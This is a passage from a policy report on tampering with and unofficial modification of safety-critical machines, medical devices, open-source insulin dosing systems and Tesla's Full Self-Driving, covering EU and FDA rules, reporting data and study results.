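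Designers can only assess tasks they know about, so the trade magazine Manufacturing AUTOMATION recommends that manufacturers and users exchange information about the work. In over half of the 202 German cases, the company bought the machine without considering the wishes of operators or maintenance staff. For nearly a third of the machines, the company had never complained to the manufacturer about design faults that affected safety, so the manufacturer may not have known about them.

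The most popular remedy in the 2020–22 survey, chosen by 72.4% of respondents, was "intelligent safeguards". These include cameras that can tell a person from a machine part and stop the robot only when somebody is in danger. They should remove much of the incentive to bypass safeguards, but the warehouse robot in the first section has such a detector, and its false stops tempt the technician to alter it. A learned safeguard therefore needs its own incentive assessment that includes its rate of false stops.

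International standards now include this approach. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the third edition of ISO 14119, covers how designers should choose and install interlocking devices and minimise foreseeable ways of defeating them. An earlier draft, from ISO (2021), has a clause on reducing the motivation to defeat them. The designer first looks for that motivation and tries to remove it. If some remains, the designer makes the device harder to defeat, for example by placing it out of reach or having the control system check that its signals are plausible. The standard is voluntary, but designers commonly use it to show that they have met their legal duties.

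### The EU's record of interventions

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. It becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023), a guide from a maker of safety equipment. Annex III of the Regulation contains the requirements that a machine's design must meet. Several concern tampering with software:

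- The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical for safety and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption.
- The machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely.
- The machine must collect evidence of interventions in its software, legitimate or not, and of changes to the software or its configuration.
- A log of interventions, and of the safety software versions uploaded after the sale, must remain available for five years after each upload, so that a national authority can check conformity.

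Together these come close to the configuration record described in the first section, except that the machine keeps it. If the warehouse robot had such a log, raising the threshold would have created an entry even though the technician reported nothing. The Regulation does not specify whether an entry must include the old value, the new value or the user's account, so how much investigators could learn from it would depend on the manufacturer.

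A log can show when the software changed, but not whether the change caused an accident or whether the new setting was more dangerous than the old one. If a whole shift shares one password, the log cannot show who made the change. Somebody also has to compare the entries with the company's work orders to distinguish approved changes from tampering.

An empty log is even weaker evidence. In most of the 202 German cases, workers had interfered with physical guards and switches, which can leave the software unchanged. Suppose that 27% of machines have a bypassed guard, as in the newer survey, and that a perfect software log would reveal one bypass in ten. A clean log would then lower the probability that a given machine has a bypassed guard from 27% to only about 25%, so someone would still have to inspect the guard itself.

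### When a modified machine counts as new

The Machinery Regulation defines substantial modification more narrowly than the AI Act does. The change may be physical or digital, but the manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned it, and it must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. That risk must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or additional measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Anyone who makes such a modification professionally takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new conformity assessment.

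If a company doubles the speed of its jar-packing robot and then needs to wire a light curtain into the safety controls, it has probably made a substantial modification. Bypassing the door may be more dangerous, but it probably does not count as one, because the remedy is to restore the old guard rather than add a new one. The same reasoning probably applies to the warehouse technician's threshold. Ordinary tampering therefore tends to be covered by workplace safety law, which governs how employers use their machines, rather than by this rule. A repair that only makes a machine safer is not a substantial modification.

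### Certifying a robot that changes itself

Some robots will alter their own software as they learn, with no technician involved, which the Regulation calls "self-evolving behaviour". If a machine-learning system that does this performs a safety function, such as detecting people, Annex I lists it among the products that need an assessment involving an outside body. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a detector that the manufacturer trained once and then froze.

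An assessor cannot test every future version of such a robot, so Annex III limits how it may behave and change. The control system must not make the robot act beyond its defined task and movement space. Neither the robot nor its operators may change settings or rules, even while the robot is learning, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. Data on the software's safety-related decisions must be kept for a year, and it must always be possible to correct the robot.

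These limits are easiest to enforce from outside the part that learns. A robot arm can try any grip if a separate, fixed controller caps its speed and keeps it inside the fence. When the learning part is the safeguard, there may be no fixed controller to catch its mistakes, and each update must pass its own check.

*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on human-shaped robots, describes how that could work. The robot runs on a fixed version of its software while it acts. In a slower cycle lasting hours to months, it uses its experience to propose an update to its decision rules, perception, memory, planning or model of its own body. A simulation tests the proposal under human oversight, and the robot installs it only if the update stays within set safety limits. The survey finds that existing systems do not explicitly prevent an update from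 removing a safety-critical ability, and that no benchmark exists for self-evolving humanoids. It proposes judging a robot across all its versions, on measures including how fast it adapts, how much it forgets and how often an update makes it less safe.

Even a good check will let some bad updates through. Suppose a robot proposes an update every night, 2% of the proposals are dangerous, and the check catches 99% of those. One robot would install a dangerous update about once in 14 years. A fleet of 200 robots that learn separately would install about 15 a year. Each robot would also be running a different version, so one robot's operating record would be weak evidence about the others.

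The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act moved machinery to a different part of the Act's Annex I, which in practice exempts it from the Act's technical duties for high-risk systems, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through later acts. The European consumer organisation BEUC objected that these acts could weaken existing safeguards, according to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*.

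The new requirements should apply by 2 August 2028. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a page on an unofficial website about the Act, they must include the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. The Act's Article 26, which requires operators to suspend a system that may be dangerous, is not listed. If the Commission does not add an equivalent, the warehouse company's duty to switch off its robot will have to come from workplace safety law.

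## Hospitals: reporting a faulty device and taking it out of use

US federal law requires a hospital to report a medical device that may have killed or seriously injured a patient, but quarantining the device is mostly a matter of hospital policy. Most of the evidence below concerns ordinary equipment such as pumps and scanners, because hospitals have reported faults in it for decades, but the same reporting rules cover AI medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,000 of these by early 2026, according to MedDeviceGuide's *AI/ML Medical Device Regulatory Guide* (2026).

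### A faulty pump

A syringe pump that should give a patient 5 millilitres of a sedative an hour empties a 50-millilitre syringe in one hour, and the patient needs a ventilator. Under a typical hospital policy, the nurse treats the patient, moves the infusion to another pump and tags the first one "do not use". The clinical engineering department, which maintains the hospital's equipment, then locks the tagged pump away.

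After a suspected overdose from a syringe pump, the nurse writes down the time and the settings on the screen, and leaves the syringe and tubing attached because a badly fitted syringe can also cause an overdose. An engineer copies the pump's event log before testing anything, since testing adds new entries that may overwrite old ones. Nobody resets the pump. A reset might make it work normally again, but it could erase the only evidence of whether the pump ran too fast or somebody typed 50 instead of 5.

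The nurse also files an internal incident report, and the hospital's risk managers decide whether the event must be reported outside the hospital. The rules are in Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, under *If I am a user facility, what reporting requirements apply to me?* (2025). The hospital has 10 work days to report a serious injury to the manufacturer, or a death to both the manufacturer and the FDA. If the nurse learns of the injury on Monday 2 March, the report is due by Monday 16 March.

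The hospital must report if it has information that reasonably suggests the pump may have contributed to a death or serious injury, even without proof that the pump was at fault. The FDA counts user error as a contribution, so the possibility that the nurse mistyped the rate doesn't excuse the hospital from reporting. But if the nurse notices after two minutes that the pump is running too fast, and nobody is hurt, Part 803 doesn't require the hospital to report. The manufacturer would have to report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, but only if it learned of the malfunction.

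The manufacturer usually wants the pump back, because it has the design documents and test equipment. But the manufacturer has an interest in blaming the nurse, and the hospital in blaming the pump, so they can examine it together or use an independent laboratory. If the pump can be repaired, an engineer tests it and signs it back into use. Otherwise the hospital scraps it once the investigation and any lawsuit are over.

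These rules come from several sources. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, sets conditions for the hospitals it pays. The Joint Commission, a private accreditation body, inspects many hospitals against those conditions and adds its own standards. The maintenance rules in this table come from the FDA's *Report on the Quality, Safety, and Effectiveness of Servicing of Medical Devices* (2018).

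| Source of the rule | What the hospital must do |
|---|---|
| Part 803 | Have written reporting procedures, report within 10 work days, keep a file on each event, send the FDA an annual summary |
| Medicare's conditions | Maintain equipment to an acceptable level of safety and quality |
| Joint Commission (as of 2018) | Keep an equipment inventory and service manuals, complete all scheduled maintenance |
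| Typical hospital policy | Tag the device and lock it away, copy its logs, decide who examines it, sign it back into use |

A hospital that knowingly keeps using a dangerous pump would probably breach Medicare's conditions. But none of the federal or Joint Commission rules in the table requires it to keep the pump unchanged for investigators. The EU AI Act goes further for high-risk AI systems by requiring a provider to inform the authorities before an investigation that could spoil the evidence.

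### When the suspect device is software

Many AI devices have no physical unit to lock away. A hospital might, for example, use a program that checks head CT scans for bleeding and moves suspicious scans to the front of the radiologists' queue. The program runs on its vendor's servers, and the emergency department, intensive care unit and stroke ward all use it. After the hospital upgrades a scanner, radiologists notice that the program has started to miss bleeds.

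Quarantine then depends partly on the vendor. The hospital can take the program out of use by switching off the flags in every ward, but it can't preserve the faulty version without the vendor's help, because the vendor may update the program overnight. It can save the scans, the program's outputs, the version number and its own settings, and ask the vendor in writing to keep a copy of the model and its logs. A contract that requires the vendor to keep them would be safer than asking after an injury.

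Switching off the program may also harm patients. Suppose that radiologists read flagged scans within 10 minutes and the others after 90, and that the program now misses one bleed in three. Patients with a bleed then wait about 37 minutes on average. If the hospital switches the program off and changes nothing else, they all wait 90 minutes. If radiologists instead read every emergency head scan within 30 minutes, patients with a bleed wait less than with the faulty program. A hospital therefore needs a fallback before it can quarantine software that many wards share.

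Part 803 applies only if the software is legally a medical device. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a US think tank, AI counts as a device if it is meant for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for similar purposes. The bleed detector counts as a device, but a program that schedules appointments usually does not, so a hospital would have no duty under Part 803 to report it even if a scheduling error delayed treatment.

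### How many faults get reported

Before hospitals had any duty to report device problems, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, measured how often they did so. For *Medical Devices* (1986), GAO asked a nationally representative sample of community hospitals about their most significant problems with ten kinds of device in 1984. The hospitals had not reported 99% of these problems to the FDA. At that rate, a fault that caused 300 problems nationwide would have produced about three reports.

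The hospitals took their own steps to prevent a recurrence in more than four-fifths of cases, most often by repairing or replacing a defective part. But they reported only about 51% of the problems to anyone outside the hospital, and 83% of those reports were oral. When a patient had been injured, they told an outsider less than half the time. Repairing a part is often legitimate, so these figures aren't evidence of widespread tampering, but they do show how local repairs can hide a fault from the manufacturer, as in the fleet example in the first section.

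Reporting became mandatory for hospitals on 28 November 1991. The FDA then received far more reports, mainly from manufacturers. But GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) found that the system gave no early warning, because the FDA did not systematically make sure that reported problems were resolved.

Later measurements are less complete. The US health department's Inspector General found that in 2007 hospitals and nursing homes sent 39% of their death and injury reports to the FDA late, according to HealthLeaders. That figure excludes reports they never sent, and the Inspector General did not estimate the number of those, according to Health Imaging's *OIG asserts FDA's CDRH is not efficient*. The 39% therefore can't be compared with GAO's 99%, and it is unclear how much under-reporting has fallen.

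The FDA inspected a group of hospitals between December 2015 and April 2016 and found that 11 had failed to report deaths within 10 working days, according to RAPS (2016), a professional society for regulatory specialists. It had chosen hospitals with known safety problems, some involving duodenoscopes, which are flexible tubes for examining the upper gut. Contaminated duodenoscopes had infected or exposed as many as 350 patients at 41 medical centres worldwide, the Los Angeles Times (2016) reported. Because the FDA chose hospitals with known safety problems, its inspections can't show how common the reporting failure is. But Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, believed these hospitals were not unique, because some hospitals sent few reports or none, according to The Cancer Letter's *FDA Finds Lapses in Reporting of Patient Harm, Deaths*.

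Manufacturers often report late too. In a 2025 study in the medical journal The BMJ, almost 30% of reports were late or lacked accurate dates, according to Citeline. Three companies accounted for 54.8% of the late reports, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025). One of them, Becton Dickinson, said its reports came from a retrospective review of two million service records rather than delayed customer complaints.

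### Why AI failures are hard to report

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) carried out what they call the first systematic assessment of how the FDA monitors AI devices already on the market. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, they examined adverse event reports from MAUDE, the FDA's main database of device problems, for about 950 devices approved between 2010 and 2023. They concluded that the existing system is not enough to assess whether AI devices are safe and effective, and suggested changes.

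The bleed detector shows why a reporting system built around individual events suits AI badly. Suppose 200 patients a year have a bleed, and the upgraded scanner lowers the share the program detects from 95% to 85%. The program now misses 30 bleeds a year instead of 10. Each miss looks like the ones the manufacturer already expected, and a radiologist finds most of them later. The fault is visible only in the miss rate, but a report on one patient doesn't include the number of scans, and the FDA warns that nobody can calculate rates from its reports.

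According to the FDA, most reports of any kind also omit the device's service history, including who worked on it and what tests followed. For AI, the equivalent would be the model version, the threshold and the type of scanner. The problem codes are also broad. According to *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, only one of the 27 top-level categories specifically covers software, and it includes both conventional programs and AI.

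*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a study of AI devices cleared up to July 2023, found adverse event reports for only 5.2% of them and recalls for 5.8%. Both rates are lower than for comparable devices without AI. The data don't show whether AI devices are safer, perhaps because many only advise a doctor, or whether hospitals don't recognise AI failures.

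### The line between servicing and remanufacturing

A hospital that repairs its own devices needs to know when a repair would make the hospital a manufacturer. The FDA's *Remanufacturing of Medical Devices* (2024), a non-binding guidance document, defines *servicing* as repair or maintenance that returns a device to the original manufacturer's safety and performance specifications. *Remanufacturing* is any act that significantly changes those specifications or the device's intended use. A hospital that remanufactures a device takes on a manufacturer's duties, such as registration, quality controls and adverse event reporting, and many devices also need a new FDA review.

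For hardware, the FDA recommends asking a series of questions about each change and about all the changes together. In its example, sharpening a coated surgical drill for the first time might be servicing, but it becomes remanufacturing after several sharpenings have worn the coating off the cutting surface and the drill cuts badly. Assessing the changes together covers the gap that Schnurr found in the EU's rules, which don't require anyone to add up a series of minor changes.

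The FDA doesn't use those questions for software because it believes traditional statistical methods can't determine the probability of a software failure. Instead it lists activities that are probably not remanufacturing, such as installing the manufacturer's updates, reinstalling its software, reverting to an earlier configuration, backing up data and collecting logs. Most other software changes probably are remanufacturing, although whoever makes a change can document why it isn't significant.

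In one of the FDA's examples, a customer service technician can check a device's status remotely, and somebody adds a function that also lets the technician change its settings, reset it, move it or make it deliver energy. The FDA classifies this as remanufacturing because the device might now move or reset unexpectedly. Installing an authorised patch on a microscope that examines the cornea is not remanufacturing.

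The hospital with the bleed detector can therefore save the logs, make a backup and return to last month's version without becoming a manufacturer, provided it has access to the software. It should make the backup first, to preserve the evidence. If it retrained the model on its own scans, it would probably be remanufacturing. It is less clear whether lowering the detection threshold would count. If the manufacturer provides a range of settings and the hospital stays within it, the hospital is probably using the device as designed. If an engineer edits a hidden file to go beyond that range, the hospital needs at least a documented reason to think the change is not significant.

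### Who should be allowed to repair devices

Manufacturers argue that outside repairers put patients at risk. At an FDA workshop in 2016, their trade association AdvaMed said that untrained people may repair devices with parts of unknown origin. It also said that the harm independent repair companies cause stays hidden because they don't have to report adverse events. MITA, which represents makers of imaging equipment, added that an incomplete service history prevents a full investigation after an accident. After the FDA published its 2018 report, MITA's *FDA Report on Medical Device Servicing* (2018) called on Congress to make independent repair companies register and report.

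Independent companies replied that they are cheaper and faster, and that manufacturers withhold the manuals, parts and training needed for a good repair. Hospital representatives described urgent repairs during patient care that had prevented a crisis. Manufacturers also have money at stake. In 24x7 Magazine's *ECRI Institute Research Underpins FDA Medical Device Servicing Report*, David Jamison of ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, said that allowing only manufacturers to service equipment could more than double its cost. In *Third Party Servicing Q and A*, a submission to Vermont's legislature, Tremble (2018) denied that manufacturers simply want control and said that registration and reporting would not be prohibitively expensive.

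The FDA's 2018 report reached four conclusions:

- The evidence was not sufficient to conclude whether or not there was a widespread public health concern that would justify more regulation.
- Many manufacturers and independent companies provided safe, effective servicing of high quality.
- Most of the comments, complaints and reports that blamed harm on poor servicing were actually about remanufacturing.
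- The US healthcare system needed independent repairers to remain available.

The FDA searched its database for reports that mentioned a repair by an independent company. It found 4,301 reports, including 40 of deaths and 294 of serious injuries. Manufacturers had submitted 4,240 of the reports. Only three of the death reports had enough information to show that servicing had caused or contributed to the death. Two of the dead were engineers working on scanners, and the third person died after a patient lift rail was reinstalled incorrectly. In a fourth case, the camera of a remanufactured imaging system that lacked FDA clearance fell on a patient and killed them.

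ECRI separately searched more than two million reports for problems due to servicing by anyone, including manufacturers, and found 86. It concluded that there was no safety problem. But a search can only find reports that mention servicing, and most omit the service history. ECRI also excluded unauthorised repairs and modifications by patients and other lay users, so its figure says little about tampering. (The next section covers patients who altered their own insulin devices.)

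AdvaMed's *Comments on FDA Report on Quality, Safety, Effectiveness of Servicing Medical Devices* (2018) objected that the FDA had contradicted itself by calling the evidence insufficient and then praising the quality of servicing. The two statements are compatible, because many companies can do good work even if nobody knows how many do bad work. But AdvaMed is right that the FDA did not show independent repair to be safe, although the manufacturers did not show that it is more dangerous than their own. Of 40 complaints about inadequate servicing, 29 were against manufacturers and 10 against independent companies, but this comparison proves little because the number of repairs each group did is unknown.

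Manufacturers make a stronger case for better records than for restricting who does repairs, because a service history would help investigators no matter who had repaired the device. The FDA nevertheless declined to make independent companies report adverse events, because it expected their reports to have the same flaws as existing ones. In 2024 it was still not enforcing its general requirements against companies that only service devices, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Clarifies Distinction Between Device Remanufacturing and Servicing in Final Guidance* (2024).

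### Approving AI updates in advance

AI devices may need frequent updates, and a new FDA review for each update could leave hospitals using a faulty version for months. A *predetermined change control plan* lets a manufacturer get changes approved in advance. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve such plans. A plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

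For the bleed detector, the plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the model on images from new scanners. The new version would have to find at least 94% of bleeds in a fixed set of test scans and raise no more false alarms than the old one. If it did, the manufacturer could release it without another FDA review. Changing the program to also detect strokes without bleeding would fall outside the plan and would probably require a new review.

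A hospital can't use the manufacturer's plan to make its own change, because the plan is part of the manufacturer's authorisation and covers only changes made by the methods it sets out. A hospital that retrained the bleed detector itself would be outside the plan, even if its version also found 94% of bleeds. The hospital would need its own authorisation, including a plan if it wanted to make further changes. A manufacturer can write a plan that allows for local versions, such as a threshold tuned to each hospital's scanners. The hospital might then supply scans and help with the tests, but the manufacturer would remain responsible for the result. Any fault report would have to name the local version as well as the product.

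## Insulin dosing: patients who altered their own devices

From about 2014, people with type 1 diabetes linked their glucose sensors and insulin pumps with dosing software they wrote and shared, because approved automated systems were slow to arrive. In a later randomised trial, one of these systems improved glucose control, and in 2023 the FDA cleared a version of another. Most of this software uses conventional control algorithms rather than machine learning, so the case is mostly not about AI. This report includes it because researchers have measured the effects of this unofficial fix unusually well.

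### Why patients did not wait

In type 1 diabetes, the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so patients must take it. The right dose changes with food, exercise, illness and sleep. Too much insulin can cause a seizure, coma or death within hours. Too little damages blood vessels over years and can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

By the early 2010s, patients could wear a continuous glucose sensor and an insulin pump, but they had to read the sensor and adjust the pump themselves. A demonstration at a 2011 security conference showed that outsiders could send commands to a Medtronic pump. *Open-source automated insulin delivery*, an international consensus statement by Braune, Lal and colleagues (2021), reports that patients used this weakness to let software control the pump. The first system was OpenAPS, which ran on a minicomputer.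 AndroidAPS and Loop, which run on phones, followed in 2015. All three were in use before the FDA approved the first commercial automated system in 2016.

Katarina Braune, a paediatrician and the statement's first author, told the Berlin Institute of Health that new devices often reach patients several years after the technology exists. The patients' motto was "#WeAreNotWaiting". The consensus group estimated that by 2021 more than 10,000 people were using these systems.

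The operator here is the patient or a parent. The pump's own software is often unchanged, but a program the manufacturer never tested decides how much insulin the pump delivers. No regulator had approved these combinations, so they count as unofficial fixes, although European law explicitly permits the reverse engineering involved.

### How the software chooses a dose

These systems adjust insulin every five minutes, according to HealthDay's *'Open Source' Automated Insulin Delivery Systems Help People With Type 1 Diabetes* (2022). In Loop, each cycle works roughly like this:

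1. The sensor sends a glucose reading to the phone.
2. The app estimates how much recent insulin has yet to act, and how much of the food that the user has entered has yet to be absorbed.
3. It predicts where glucose is heading.
4. It calculates how much more or less insulin would bring the prediction to the user's target.
5. It tells the pump to raise, lower or suspend the background flow of insulin for a short period.
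6. At the next reading, it compares the prediction with what happened and corrects for the difference.

Suppose a patient's glucose is 200 mg/dL, the target is 110, and the patient hasn't eaten recently. One unit of earlier insulin has yet to act, and the patient has set the app to assume that each unit lowers glucose by 40. The app predicts a fall to 160, which is 50 above the target, so it calculates that 1.25 more units are needed. To deliver them over half an hour, it raises the background flow by 2.5 units an hour, then recalculates five minutes later.

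If a unit actually lowers this patient's glucose by 80, those 2.25 units could take it down to 20, which is life-threatening. Loop therefore limits the rate of delivery and stops the insulin when actual or predicted glucose falls below a set threshold. If the phone loses contact with the pump, the temporary rate expires and the pump returns to its normal programme. But no software can remove insulin already delivered, so accurate settings are very important.

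Loop uses model predictive control. OpenAPS and AndroidAPS use hand-written rules that make several predictions and are designed to keep the lowest one within the target range. Engineers can read both kinds of program line by line, which is not possible with the weights of a neural network.

### What the two main studies found

The strongest evidence comes from CREATE, a randomised trial of a modified version of AndroidAPS, reported in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022). *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed people in the United States who had chosen to start Loop. Both studies measured the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL and counted severe lows, in which glucose falls so far that the patient typically needs someone else's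 help.

| | CREATE trial | Loop study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 97 people aged 7 to 70 | 558 new users aged 1 to 71 |
| Comparison | 44 people assigned to the automated system, 53 to a sensor and pump without it | The same people before and after starting Loop |
| Length | 24 weeks | 6 months |
| Time in target range | From 61.2% to 71.2% with the system, from 57.7% to 54.5% without it | From 67% to 73% |
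| Severe lows | None in either group | 181 per 100 person-years before, 18.7 during |

CREATE assigned the automated system at random, so differences in motivation or income are unlikely to explain the result. After adjustment, the automated group spent 14 percentage points more time in the target range, or about 3 hours 21 minutes more a day. The 95% confidence interval was 9.2 to 18.8 points, so even the low end is more than two hours a day.

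The trial is much weaker evidence about rare harm, because the automated group contributed only about 20 person-years of use. By the reasoning used for the warehouse robot's 3,000 clean trials, no severe lows in 20 person-years rules out only rates above about 15 per 100 person-years. The participants also knew which treatment they had and started with fairly good glucose control. Few had low incomes, according to 2 Minute Medicine.

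CREATE also tested one version of the software, with one sensor and a pump that was not yet on sale, so its result may not apply to a different version linked to an old second-hand pump.

The Loop study covered about 273 person-years of ordinary use, with instructions from the patient community and no formal customer support. But the participants had all chosen to use Loop. Their average HbA1c, a blood test that reflects glucose over several months, was already 6.8%, and 70% of those who reported household income had at least $100,000 a year. The study had no control group, and the researchers excluded 241 of the 799 people who enrolled, mostly for supplying too little data. If people who had trouble with Loop were more likely to stop sending data, the results look better than they should.

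Still, Loop probably caused much of the rise in time in range. The improvement appeared on the first day and lasted for six months. It was also larger at night (from 66% to 76%) than during the day (from 67% to 72%). A newly motivated patient can count carbohydrates more carefully by day but can't adjust a pump while asleep.

The tenfold fall in severe lows is less convincing. Participants recalled the earlier events, and nobody checked them. During the study, they answered weekly prompts and researchers reviewed each report. Some people may also have started Loop because they had just had a few bad months, and the next few would probably have been better anyway. The sensors recorded a much smaller change. The typical participant's time below 54 mg/dL, a dangerously low level, fell by 0.05 percentage points, or less than a minute a day. Researchers attributed one of the 51 severe lows during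 the study to Loop, and it did not involve a seizure or loss of consciousness.

Neither study compared an unofficial system with an approved automated one. Wilkinson and de Bock (2023), in *Analysis of "Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System"*, report that a small four-week randomised trial of AndroidAPS in 20 people found results similar to those of commercial systems and raised no safety concerns. Hejla, Hawke and colleagues (2026), in *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes*, examined past records of young patients in British Columbia and also found similar glucose control on open-source systems and a commercial one. Those patients were not randomly assigned, so families who built their own system may have differed from the others. The evidence supports automated dosing much more strongly than it supports choosing an unofficial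 system when an approved one is available.

### The FDA's warning

On 17 May 2019 the FDA warned patients and doctors against using unauthorised diabetes devices, after a patient had an insulin overdose that needed medical attention. The patient had an authorised glucose sensor, but used an unauthorised device with an unauthorised algorithm to convert its signal into glucose values, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication* (2019). An unauthorised dosing system then used those values. If such a converter reads too high, the dosing software will give too much insulin even if its own code has no errors.

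The overdose illustrates the FDA's main objection, which is that combining devices not designed to work together creates risks no regulator has evaluated, even if each device works well alone. A single case can't show how often these systems cause harm. The agency said it was illegal for companies to market unauthorised devices. It advised patients to use only devices it had reviewed, and acknowledged that some built their own because of cost or personal preference.

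Quality control is another weakness. Volunteer developers test new code, then share an experimental version for other users to try before the general release. This can catch many faults, but no outside body has to approve the release. Users install updates themselves, so many versions may be in use at once. There is also no official training or telephone helpline.

Responsibility is also unclear. Open-source software has no manufacturer with a duty to report harm, so reporting depends on users, doctors and volunteers. If the software injures somebody, its programmers, the pump's manufacturer, the clinic or the patient might be accountable. When Braune and colleagues wrote, no legal case had settled the question.

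### The case for supporting patients

People with type 1 diabetes can't stop taking insulin while they wait for a better device, and dosing by hand is dangerous too. An unofficial system therefore needs to be safer than the patient's alternative, which may be years of manual dosing. That alternative depends on the country. According to *Initiation of Hybrid Closed‐Loop Artificial Pancreas System Improves Glycemic Control*, a case report from China published in January 2026, no commercial automated system was approved there, so patients had to rely on unofficial ones.

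Patients also had reasons beyond their glucose readings. In a multinational survey that Braune and colleagues cite, almost everyone who built a system wanted better long-term health, a lighter daily burden, and better sleep. Parents of children with diabetes especially valued better sleep because they often wake at night to check glucose.

The consensus statement appeared in print in January 2022, before CREATE reported its results. Forty-four health professionals and four legal experts contributed to it. It advised doctors to support patients who chose unofficial systems, though it did not recommend those systems over commercial ones for everybody. Doctors should explain that the systems are unregulated, discuss approved alternatives, record the conversation, help with settings if they have the experience, and report any harm. If a doctor refuses to discuss the system, the patient can still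 use it, and the settings may go unchecked.

The contributors were chosen for their experience with open-source systems, so they may have viewed these systems more favourably than most doctors do. Nine professional organisations endorsed the statement, including the International Diabetes Federation, but Australia's main diabetes bodies did not, according to AusDoc's *International panel offers consensus guidance for loopers*.

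### How Loop became an approved product

In 2018 Tidepool, a US non-profit that makes diabetes software, decided to seek FDA clearance for Loop, according to DiabetesWise's *Tidepool Loop*. Tidepool staff helped write the Loop study, which said that Tidepool would use the data to support its application. The FDA received the application on 17 December 2020 and cleared it on 23 January 2023, according to 510k Database's *K203689 Tidepool Loop*.

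The cleared product, Tidepool Loop, had several things that the unofficial app lacked:

- **A responsible manufacturer.** Tidepool holds the clearance and has a manufacturer's legal duties, including reporting harm.
- **Authorised parts.** The app works only with sensors and pumps that the FDA has authorised for use in combined systems. It no longer needs the separate radio link that unofficial users bought to reach older pumps.
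- **Defined users.** It is available only on prescription, for people aged six and over with type 1 diabetes, according to the American College of Physicians' *FDA clears marketing of mobile app for automated insulin dosing* (2023).
- **A procedure for changes.** Tidepool and the FDA agreed on steps for adding a new sensor or pump without another submission, its chief executive told T1D Exchange.

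The last item works much like the predetermined change control plans in the previous section, although the 510(k) Database lists no such formal plan for this clearance.

The FDA cleared Loop on the basis of real-world evidence, according to Sequel Med Tech's *Sequel Brings twiist™ Nationwide, Redefining Automated Insulin Delivery Category with Industry-First Innovation* (2026). It did not require a randomised trial. Data from people who had used Loop without approval therefore helped it gain clearance.

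Patients could not use the app as soon as it was cleared, because it needed a compatible pump. Medtronic and Tidepool ended their joint project, and Insulet, another pump maker, concentrated on its own automated system. Fierce Biotech's *Deka-designed, Tidepool-powered automated insulin pump looks to make waves* reported that the FDA cleared Tidepool's software with a pump called twiist in March 2024, for people aged six and over. Sequel, which sells the pump, planned to launch it by the end of June 2025 and made it available across the United States in March 2026, about 11 years after patients first used Loop.

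The approved version still lacks some functions that unofficial ones have. Tidepool asked the FDA in July 2026 to review Loop 2.0, which can automatically give larger single doses when glucose rises. It also plans a randomised trial of a later version that handles meals the user hasn't entered. The 2021 consensus statement described open-source systems that already had both functions, though it warned that glucose could run high after unannounced meals. Some patients will therefore have a reason to prefer unofficial software even where they can buy an approved system.

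### What made this fix testable

Researchers could test these systems because of conditions that many unofficial fixes lack. The code was open, so anyone with the skill could inspect it, and researchers could run the algorithms on a computer simulation of type 1 diabetes. The trial in New Zealand could also use a named version of the software rather than one patient's private modification.

Users also shared their data. In the Loop study, the app streamed its records to Tidepool, and researchers asked participants to export a monthly report of their software version and settings. Together, the records and reports documented how each system was configured, which the warehouse technician never did.

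Most adult users knew they were running unapproved software and accepted the risk for themselves. AndroidAPS requires new users to complete learning tasks over several weeks before it unlocks its advanced functions. Consent is harder for children and teenagers, who make up at least a fifth of users, because a parent often makes the decision.

Finally, the outcome was easy to measure. A sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, which can reveal within days that a setting regularly pushes glucose too high or too low. Severe lows are much rarer, and detecting a change in their rate takes hundreds of person-years of data.

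## Tesla owners who unlocked Full Self-Driving without approval

In 2026, Tesla owners in Europe, China, South Korea and Turkey used third-party devices to switch on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, where regulators had not approved it. Tesla disabled the system remotely, and South Korea treated the unlocking as a crime. These drivers left almost no data on how their altered cars performed, unlike the patients in the previous section, who shared data from their devices. Some drivers also tried to stop their cars from recording the change.

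Despite its name, Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system. It uses eight cameras and a neural network to steer, accelerate and brake, including in city traffic, while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. In South Korea, Tesla certified it as Level 2 on a six-level scale of driving automation, which leaves the driver liable for any crash, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving rolls out in Korea as authorities stress driver liability* (2025).

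### From the first warning to the police cases

Tesla launched FSD in South Korea on 23 November 2025, but only for cars built in the United States. Most Teslas sold there now come from Shanghai, and a software lock keeps FSD switched off in them. The devices, which cost about €500, bypassed this lock.

- **31 March 2026:** South Korea's transport ministry warned owners that unlocking FSD was illegal, after Tesla Korea reported a software vulnerability, according to DigitalToday.
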